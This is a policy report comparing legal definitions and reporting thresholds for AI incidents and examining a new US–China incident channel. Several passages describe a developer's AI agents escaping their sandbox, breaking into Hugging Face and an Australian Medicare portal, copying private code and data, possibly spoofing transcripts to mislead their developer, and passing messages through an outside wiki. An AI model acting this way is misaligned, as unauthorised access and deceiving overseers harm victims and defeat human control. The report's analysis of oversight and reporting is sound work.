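The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has complained about this. The complaint seems fair. Under a literal reading, an attack that shut down a power station for a week would not count as a disruption if engineers restarted it, because the shutdown was reversible. The Act also doesn't require harm to fundamental rights to be serious, so a small leak of personal data might count while the theft of a company's entire source code might not.

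Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report an incident to the country where it occurred, normally within 15 days (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). An agent taking a hacking test is unlikely to be such a system, so Article 55 is more relevant. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission's draft guidance covers only Article 73, so it does not help these developers decide what to report.

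The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Under the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that has signed the Code must report "a serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that its model was involved. This category includes cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The company must report a breach even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused it. The duty applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include tests before release.

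But the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and Article 3(49) has no cybersecurity category. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that caused none of the four harms. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, since they gave such breaches their own deadline. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

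The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A developer never has to report a near miss separately. It has to include data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident, and it can leave this data until the final report, which is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

### California's definition

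California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
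- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that, in "a single incident", a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices.

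Only the deception category covers incidents that cause no actual harm. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit some of the other categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The deception category also has an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a company doesn't have to report deception that occurs in such a test.

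SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, slightly broader definition, under which the theft of model weights also counts if it damages property. Gomez and colleagues quote this definition when they criticise the law. The duty to report uses the narrower one, so their criticism applies even more strongly to that duty.

The law clearly covers events inside a laboratory. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A sandbox escape that harmed nobody could appear in a summary, but only if the developer considered it relevant to catastrophic risk.

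### The dispute over "loss of control"

SB 53 does not define loss of control, and experts disagree about what it means. The narrow definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026 applies only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Code of Practice describes the risk more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This would include a case where a company lost that ability for a few hours and easily regained it.

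*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the report's definition because it is narrow. Gruetzemacher argues that catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response than worrying ones, and that a definition covering both makes planning harder. He concedes that the field has no agreed definition and that other frameworks use broader ones.

He also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, because the two require different kinds of containment. He uses "accidental" to mean large systemic failures, such as people becoming so dependent on AI that they cannot switch it off, or many agents interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. A badly configured sandbox would not qualify unless control became extremely difficult to regain.

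Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, a person or organisation needs four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening
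- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- subordinate systems whose goals fit the main one

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can lose control by degrees, and one party can lose it while another keeps it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI has disrupted something they rely on. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control in this sense already happens, even though current AI is far below superintelligence.

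The disagreement affects how to classify a case like Hugging Face. OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what they had done, so nobody lost control on Gruetzemacher's definition. On the definition from Chin and colleagues, OpenAI lost control of its test for several days. Their framework helps explain how this happened. Sensing worked, because OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious scanning in June, but staff let the run continue. Hugging Face also lost some control of its own servers.

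Chin and colleagues' account is better for investigating what went wrong, but it would be a poor trigger for an international warning because many ordinary software failures also stop people from achieving their goals. It would be wise to keep "loss of control" for emergencies, as Gruetzemacher does, and to use plainer words for everything else. A government that told a rival it had lost control of an AI system might cause undue alarm if the incident was a break-in that engineers had already stopped. Companies would also have good reason to deny that they had lost control if the duty to report depended on that phrase.

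### The choices behind the definitions

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Events before release | Several small events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | Yes | Included | Can count as one incident |
| OECD, hazard | No, plausible harm is enough | Included | Can count as one hazard |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Yes | Doubtful | No rule for adding them up |
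| Code of Practice | Probably | Apparently included | One report can cover similar incidents |
| SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | Included | Catastrophe threshold applies to "a single incident" |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, loss of control | No, but control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain | Included | Can involve several AI systems |

Under the OECD and EU definitions, a harm counts as an incident whether a user ordered it, a developer was careless or the agent acted on its own. This suits a warning system, because a victim often cannot tell an accident from an attack at first. SB 53 is narrower and counts a cyberattack towards a catastrophic risk mainly when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 might therefore fall outside the law, however much damage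 it did, because people were running it.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the US federal government. Other governments would probably want a similar exemption for their intelligence agencies in any agreement. The exemption would reduce reporting less than it might seem to, since a government is unlikely to report its own espionage even if an agreement required it.

Related actions can be counted as incidents in different ways. AISI's hacking exercise in July produced 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 test runs, which could be 19 incidents, 10 or one. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 and the AI Act for assessing incidents one at a time, so that many small harms with the same cause may never reach a threshold. They contrast this with EU rules that require banks and other financial firms to combine related IT incidents that share a root cause. The break-ins during Irregular's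 tests are a good argument for doing the same with AI, because four developers each saw only their own part of the problem, and a government that received all four reports could have connected them.

### Three cases

The table below applies the definitions to Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and an invented case in which an agent escapes its sandbox onto the developer's own network, but staff shut it down before it reaches anyone else's systems. The answers are the author's interpretation, and a regulator or court might disagree.

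| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare | Contained escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard, possibly an incident | Hazard |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful | Probably not a serious incident | Not a serious incident |
| Code of Practice | Probably reportable within five days | Doubtful | Near miss at most |
| SB 53 | Doubtful; depends on deception | Probably not reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
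| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Not loss of control | Not loss of control | Not loss of control |

The Hugging Face case is an incident under the OECD's definition because the agents took private code, which probably violated intellectual property rights. It would meet the AI Act's definition if the agents caused "serious harm to property", but copying code does not deprive the owner of it. The case could also qualify as a breach of fundamental rights if any of the private datasets the agents copied from held Europeans' personal data.

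The Act's exclusion for work done before a model reaches the market might also cover OpenAI's unreleased research model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "placing on the market" includes using a model for internal processes essential to a product or service for others, but a test of hacking ability probably does not qualify. If the Code applied, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report, five days after it discovered its agents' role.

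Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing public suggests damage approaching $1 billion, so only SB 53's deception category might apply. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and some of the transcripts that investigators examined were spoofed, which might count if the agents did it to mislead OpenAI. The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But OpenAI could reply that an attempt to cheat on a test does not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it is hard to say who would win.

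The Medicare breach is even harder to fit into these laws. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had opened patient records, and reading statistics and leaving a small test file is not obviously serious harm to property. Obligations under EU law would rarely protect data held by an Australian agency. The best argument for a report is that entering a national health agency's portal is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, and a five-day deadline counted from that date would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code does not require that office to tell Australia.

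None of these laws clearly requires a report of the contained escape.

### How broad the definition should be

The case for a narrow, harm-based definition is reasonable. Officials have limited time, and a company can usually recognise a death or a power cut without much legal advice. SB 53's thresholds are also clear. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that such high thresholds leave out incidents of moderate severity. The 2026 break-ins seem to be incidents of this kind.

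A more basic problem with waiting for harm is that the developer can see what its agent did, but the harm happens on somebody else's systems. Gomez and colleagues make this point about stolen model weights and help with weapons, and it applies equally to break-ins. A definition that requires harm would give a company a legal reason to wait for more facts, as OpenAI did before telling Australia.

A narrow definition also excludes escapes that were caught early, when a warning could do the most good. OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline on 5 July, six days before its agents began running commands at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report contained escapes, an outsider might have asked whether it was safe to resume testing two days later, though it's also possible that nobody would have read the report in time.

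Whether there would be too many reports depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations. Even if each had suffered a separate incident, that would mean roughly two reports a week since November 2025 from one of the largest developers, which a government office could handle. Counting every contained escape would add more, but nobody has published a figure that shows how many. Developers run so many tests (Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in July) that even a rare kind of failure could produce many reports.

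Trade secrets are a more serious objection, especially if a report might reach a rival government. A full report under the Code includes the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any safeguards that failed. Competitors and attackers would both want this information. But a broad definition does not require such detailed reports. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law. A first warning between governments could be equally brief.

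The most workable definition of an incident for an agreement is probably unauthorised access by an AI agent to a computer system that belongs to neither its developer nor its user. This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents without anyone having to prove harm or establish what the agent intended. The harm could then determine how urgent the warning is. Developers could report contained escapes as totals every few months, much as SB 53 already requires them to summarise internal risks.

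Some cases would still be hard to classify under this definition, such as the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used for messages, apparently without hacking it. The wiki's owners would certainly have wanted to know, but the German government probably didn't need a formal warning from Washington.

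## When an incident should be reported to another state

Even if governments agree on what an incident is, they still have to decide which incidents to report to one another. Gomez and colleagues found no working test for this in existing AI rules, so they designed one and tried it on ten incidents. Finance and public health already have their own tests, with very different thresholds.

### The eight criteria

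Gomez and colleagues collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order until one produces an outcome. "Escalate" means governments need to cooperate to investigate or respond. "Alert" means others should get a warning, but no joint response is needed. "Discard" leaves the incident to the developer or the national authorities.

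1. AI causation. The assessor asks whether an AI system was part of the chain of causes, and discards the incident only if reasonably sure that it was not. If the evidence is poor, the incident stays in while somebody investigates.
2. Scope. Some laws leave out fields such as defence. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Immediate triggers. Three kinds of event escalate at once, without proof of harm: an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a dangerous model's weights leave the developer's hands and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system.
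4. Pattern. The assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The search goes back about 30 days for a technical cause, such as a shared model, 60 days for a similar setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. If there is a match, the assessor adds the harms together.
5. Harm. The assessor checks ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and rates the severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 4 or 5 in any category means escalation.
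6. Cross-border spread. Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. If harm is still spreading across borders, the incident escalates when stopping it requires action in another country or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it becomes an alert.
7. Irreversibility. An incident that has stopped spreading still escalates if it did permanent damage with consequences for other countries.
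8. Near miss. A near miss becomes an alert if it could have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly happen at another developer or in another country. The assessor discards the rest.

The immediate triggers exist because, in these cases, a warning would be useless if it came after the harm. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly argues that governments should agree on red lines before a crisis. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as threat reporting, even if governments had not yet finished a comprehensive treaty.

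Gomez and colleagues did not include intent to cause harm in their criteria. An assessor can rarely determine intent in the first hours, and health authorities report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out is sensible for AI agents too, since Hugging Face could not tell who had sent the agents in its systems.

The irreversibility criterion has some mathematics behind it. *D* is the share of the harm that nobody can undo, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). The assessor estimates it separately at four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring whatever it damaged in society. Each stage depends on the one before, so if the developer cannot regain control, *D* is 1 for everything that follows. The overall damage *I* is then

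*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the usual cost per victim, *N* is the number of victims and *C*ᵣ is the cost of getting back to some workable state. Suppose an agent corrupts records at 200 hospitals, at $1 million each, a tenth of the damage is permanent, and getting the hospitals working again costs $5 million. The total is $25 million.

The formula only illustrates the idea. In practice, the assessor decides using the worst value of *D* that fits the first reports, and can lower it later. Gomez and colleagues borrow this rule from environmental economics, where an uncertain and possibly permanent loss is a reason to keep options open. The reasoning is sound, but a worst-case *D* will almost never be exactly zero, so nearly every incident would pass the first half of the criterion. The result would then depend on whether the damage matters to other countries, which officials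 may find very hard to judge from their own capital.

### The test on ten incidents

Five of the ten incidents escalated:

- the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025
- sexualised deepfakes that users of the chatbot Grok made without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour
- psychological harm linked to chatbots
- an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence
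- an operation, part of the same campaign, to plant disinformation in AI training data

Two incidents became alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The three discarded incidents were an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed link to AI, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had allegedly flagged the attacker's conversations but not told the police.

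These results are weak evidence that the framework leads to good decisions. The people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the answers, and nobody independently assessed what the right answers were. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge differently, and recommend exercises with outside participants. Their ten cases also overlap, since the data-planting operation was part of the influence campaign.

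Gomez and colleagues discarded the military case under a military exclusion, although the framework excludes no field. They estimate the case's severity at level 5, so the rule as written would have escalated it, and the totals would have been six, two and two. They also give conflicting accounts of the deepfakes, which in one passage escalate because of their combined severity and in another reach only level 3 and escalate because they crossed borders. An official with an hour to decide would probably have at least as much trouble applying the framework.

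The exercise was more useful for finding questions that nobody can answer yet. In nearly every case, the missing evidence included records that only an AI developer or, for Moltbook, the platform's operator could provide.

### Why serious incidents can go unreported

Gomez and colleagues conclude that even a good threshold works only if somebody has the data that would show an incident happening and everyone shares definitions of the harms in question. The pattern criterion, for example, depends on both. One company can notice that its own model has failed twice, but it cannot see the same behaviour at a competitor. A central body could connect the two companies' incidents only if both companies described them in compatible terms.

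They identify four features of current rules that make officials miss incidents. Two appeared earlier, in the discussion of statutory definitions: waiting for confirmed harm and judging incidents one at a time. A third is a threshold written in legal language that nobody can test quickly. An on-call engineer can count affected servers but can hardly decide on the spot whether an agent has infringed EU law on fundamental rights.

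Another mistake is to treat a continuing condition as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This problem has no clear start or end. If a rule requires reporting it whenever it is present, the reports will never stop and officials will stop paying attention. If the rule requires a distinct event, it will never apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal level and reporting sharp increases, as financial regulators do with fraud.

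OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. If such incidents continue every week, a sudden doubling may deserve a warning to other states more than any single case does. Detecting a doubling would require a consistent count of incidents, and no government has published one.

### Thresholds in California, finance and health

SB 53 sets a clear threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The threshold is so high that no publicly described break-in of 2026 came close to meeting it.

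The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, combines several much lower thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) makes an incident "major", and therefore reportable, if it affects a critical service and also meets at least two of these conditions:

- It affects more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. There are similar limits for transactions and for other financial firms.
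- It lasts more than 24 hours, or interrupts an important service for more than two.
- It has an impact in two or more EU member states.
- It costs the firm more than €100,000.
- It compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business or its ability to comply with regulations.
- It affects the firm's reputation, for which media coverage is enough.

The firm doesn't have to count any of this, or wait until it knows the effects, before an intrusion becomes reportable if somebody has gained "successful, malicious and unauthorised access" that may lead to data losses. Smaller incidents are also reportable together if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and jointly meet the test. Six months is about twice the longest window that Gomez and colleagues propose, and would suit AI break-ins better because developers took months to find some of them. Anthropic's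 case from January, which came to light in August, could easily have fallen outside a 90-day window.

Under DORA, an incident is relevant to another member state if its root cause originated there or if it had a significant impact there. The authorities then pass on the full report without anonymising it. Gomez and colleagues' framework has no root-cause test, and its cross-border criterion counts only the countries that suffered harm. The Medicare breach fails that criterion because it harmed only Australia, even though an American company's agent caused it and Australia did not know. Under DORA's test, the breach would have been relevant to both countries.

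But DORA requires the victim to report, which would not have helped Australia either. For AI agents, the duty to report would have to fall on the developer's side. Rival governments would also be unlikely to exchange the full, unanonymised reports that EU members share with each other.

The word "malicious" might also cause trouble. An agent that breaks into a portal to finish a research task has no malice in any ordinary sense, and its developer would argue this. An agreement on AI should drop "malicious" and keep "unauthorised".

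Public health authorities use a short list and four questions. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) must always go to the World Health Organization (WHO), in whatever context it occurs. WHO's *IHR Brief 2* describes a second group of dangerous diseases that governments must always assess but do not always have to report. For these, and for any other event of possible international concern, including one of unknown cause, officials ask:

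- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

An event is reportable if two of the answers are yes. Otherwise, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* tells governments to hold off and reassess when more information becomes available. This is a useful alternative to discarding an incident, since first reports about an AI agent are often incomplete. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), which amended the Regulations, gives governments 24 hours to notify WHO. The period starts once officials have assessed the event, so slow assessment can still delay a warning.

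Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reports that the 2024 amendments also include a specific duty to report clusters of severe respiratory disease whose cause is unknown or new. The AI equivalent would be an intrusion that looks like the work of an autonomous agent but hasn't been traced, as was the case at Hugging Face from 16 to 20 July.

Gomez and colleagues modelled the immediate triggers in their framework on the always-notify list. The four questions could work for AI with small changes, such as asking about harm to computer systems instead of health. The question about whether an event is "unusual or unexpected" would need some care. An agent breaking into a government portal was clearly unexpected in June 2026, but after a year of such cases an official could honestly answer no, so the rule would produce fewer warnings as the problem became more common.

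The next table applies all three tests to the two best-known cases. For DORA, it treats Hugging Face and Medicare as if they were financial firms. It also adapts the health questions to computer systems. The answers are interpretations that officials could dispute.

| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met |
| DORA | Met: production systems entered, more than 24 hours, media coverage | Depends mainly on whether the access was "malicious" |
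| Annex 2 | Met: serious and unexpected | Probably met: unexpected, and the same could happen in other countries |

### Hugging Face and Medicare under the eight criteria

The same two cases are harder to judge under Gomez and colleagues' framework, which they finished before either break-in.

| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Scope | In scope | In scope |
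| 3. Immediate trigger | Depends on the meaning of "confirmed ability" | Depends on the same phrase |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, with Medicare 23 days earlier | Yes, with Hugging Face 23 days later |
| 5. Harm | Private code and data copied; level 3 or 4 | Non-public files read; level 1 or 2 |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Only if a customer abroad suffered harm | No, if judged alone |
| 7. Irreversibility | Copying is hard to undo; effects abroad unclear | Little permanent harm known |
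| 8. Near miss | Yes | Probably |
| Result if judged alone, without criterion 3 | Alert, or escalate at level 4 or with harm abroad | Probably an alert |

The Hugging Face incident falls on the border between severity levels 3 and 4. Level 3 means a significant impact that requires intervention, and level 4 means a serious and potentially lasting one. The company could replace stolen credentials, which suggests level 3, but it could not be sure of recovering every copy of its private code. Medicare's near miss is also arguable, because nothing public shows how close the agent came to patient records.

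The pattern criterion would have made the biggest difference to Australia. In both cases an OpenAI agent broke into an outside system to get something it could not obtain legitimately, and the 23 days between them fit within even the shortest window. Together, the two break-ins affected systems in the United States and Australia, so the sixth criterion would require escalation if reading non-public files counts as harm. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in by 20 July and had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. From 12 August, it had enough information to connect the two without data from any other company.

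The immediate trigger could have escalated both cases sooner, depending on what "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" means. One interpretation is that a developer keeps control as long as it has the power to stop the agents. OpenAI would then never have lost control of the Hugging Face run, because it could have ended the run at any time and the agents had no way of preventing it. Gomez and colleagues seem to take this view. They found no loss of control in the espionage campaign because Anthropic could still disrupt it, and none in the case of the agent that attacked the volunteer because its developer could still intervene. Yet nobody had identified that agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is hard to see who could have confirmed that the developer was able to intervene.

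The other interpretation emphasises "confirmed" and depends on what is known at the time. While the agents were inside Hugging Face, OpenAI had not connected them with the break-in, so it could not have confirmed that it was able to correct their actions. The same was true of the Medicare breach for up to 55 days. Under this interpretation, both incidents would require immediate escalation, regardless of the harm they caused.

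Under this interpretation, the developer meets the condition only while it is unaware of the problem and so cannot report it, and usually stops meeting it soon after finding out. The rule would therefore have to cover past loss of control as well, but then every break-in that a developer discovered late would go straight to foreign governments as an emergency, and almost no alerts would be about AI agents.

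It would be better to reserve the immediate trigger for developers that know about a problem and cannot fix it. A company could have, say, 24 hours after discovering an escape to show that it has stopped every agent involved. If it could not, its government would escalate. OpenAI would probably have passed this test in both cases. Australia would still have needed a warning, but it could have received one under an ordinary duty to report unauthorised access, without anyone declaring an emergency.

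### Thresholds for the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings about dangerous AI incidents. Before the two governments met again in November, VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, asked American specialists what might be reported through it. The specialists were partly predicting what the two sides would accept, so their answers are not fully worked-out proposals.

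Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that a likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the United States or China. Taken literally, this covers the Hugging Face incident, because the company is American. But the agents were American too, and it is unclear why the United States would have to tell China about them. If the rule applies only when an agent from one country enters a system in the other, none of the publicly described cases of 2026 clearly qualifies. That may be only because the countries of Irregular's victims and most of the organisations that OpenAI informed remain undisclosed.

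Triolo's trigger would have applied to the Medicare breach if Australia and the United States had agreed on it, and to the break-ins at Indian organisations if the developers involved were in a country that had signed up. It is the only one of the three ideas that would clearly have led to warnings about the kind of incident that happened in 2026.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example if an AI system carried out a cyberattack by accident and a hospital had to close. On the public evidence, no incident in 2026 would have met this threshold. The Hugging Face incident came closest, but nobody has published a figure for the company's losses.

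With a high threshold, rival governments would not have to reveal minor failures by their leading companies, and each would know that any message it received was important. But officials who have never used a channel may use it badly in their first emergency, and they would learn nothing from earlier, smaller incidents. Chan's high threshold is probably easier to negotiate, but Triolo's lower one would do more good.

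Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Nearly all the publicly described break-ins by developers' own agents in 2026 would count as accidents. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would count as an attack, and it shows why the distinction is useful. Anthropic blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, so an American message to China about the campaign would have been an accusation, and China would have been very unlikely to respond by sharing technical details. If a channel carried many such messages, it might soon become useless for reporting accidents.

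But a victim often cannot tell the two apart at first, so it should be able to report the cause as unknown in its first message.

Sisson also said that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. This would work well as a level above Triolo's trigger. Technical staff would exchange brief notices about unauthorised access across the border, and would refer an incident to senior officials only if it caused serious harm of the kind Chan described or threatened critical systems. None of the known break-ins in 2026 would have reached the leaders.

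Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. Until it does, even a well-chosen threshold for notifying another state would depend on American companies choosing to report incidents to the US government.

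## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Each government devoted one sentence to it in its summary of a summit. American officials have since said a little more about what they want from it, but neither government has published rules for using it.

### From Beijing in May to Miami in December

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before, at talks in Geneva in May 2024 and when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments never turned the Beijing talks into a formal arrangement.

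The channel dates from a meeting in New York on 20 September between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating it. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026) adds that he hoped for a shared view of the main risks, including AI agents that get out of control.

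One commentator has suggested a more specific motive. On 18 September CNN reported that an AI chatbot used by American military analysts had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) points out that the New York meeting took place two days after the story, and that neither government has connected the two. The link is therefore a guess. Although no agent had entered anyone's computers, the two countries came close to a confrontation over an AI system's mistake. Nobody has said whether the new channel would cover such a mistake.

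The White House published a fact sheet on the agreement late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. It announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

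China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference could matter in a dispute, because an official who took the American phrase literally could argue that no superintelligent system exists yet, so there has never been an "SI incident" to report.

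In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This would make the developer's government responsible for warning the other first.

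Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention the channel. The White House had not yet published its account when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

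The officials' dialogue did not take place at the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still describes it as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November. According to UDN, the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. Trump and Xi then expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. Discussion of AI there will have to share time with a dispute over American chip exports and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

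Both governments have therefore committed in writing to a channel and a dialogue, and to very little else. The details about exchanging testing methods, giving prompt warnings and addressing concerns about runaway agents all come from Bessent's remarks. Bessent also mentioned an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

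### What the two governments have not made public

Four basic facts about the channel are missing:

- who works at each end, and whether anyone is there at night
- what kind of incident triggers a message
- what a message has to contain
- whether the recipient has to acknowledge a message, investigate it or reply

On present evidence, trade officials are the most likely to run the channel. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, the regular talks on tariffs and related matters. UDN reports that preparations for the November round are going through the same mechanism, with Bessent and He in charge.

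The one advantage of this arrangement is that the trade officials already meet. The September talks were their eighth round. But trade negotiators don't usually have an office that handles computer break-ins around the clock, and if the truce collapsed in January, the AI channel might end too. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Either would suit the channel better than the trade talks do.

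It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz notes. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Huxiu's commentator reports a more political disagreement about who decides that a threat to national security is serious. In that account, China insists on equal terms and is unwilling to let one side define the threshold. Such commentary is weak evidence of what negotiators said to each other, but the concern is plausible because a government that sets the threshold alone could demand reports about the other country's companies while exempting its own.

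Failing to specify the recipient's duties may cause the most trouble. If a government doesn't reply to a warning, the sender can't tell whether anyone has read it, believed it or begun to protect the victim.

### One alert, from a company's logs to a reply from Beijing

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, an American developer discovers that one of its agents broke into a hospital group's network in Chengdu three weeks earlier and copied some passwords. It is already Saturday morning in China. A warning would have to go through eight steps.

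1. The company establishes what happened. Its records show the network address that the agent reached, but the address may belong to a cloud provider rather than to the hospital. The company may also wait for more facts, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.
2. The company tells the US government. No federal law requires it to. Its lawyers may prefer to write to the hospital directly, or to say nothing until they know whether the company is liable.
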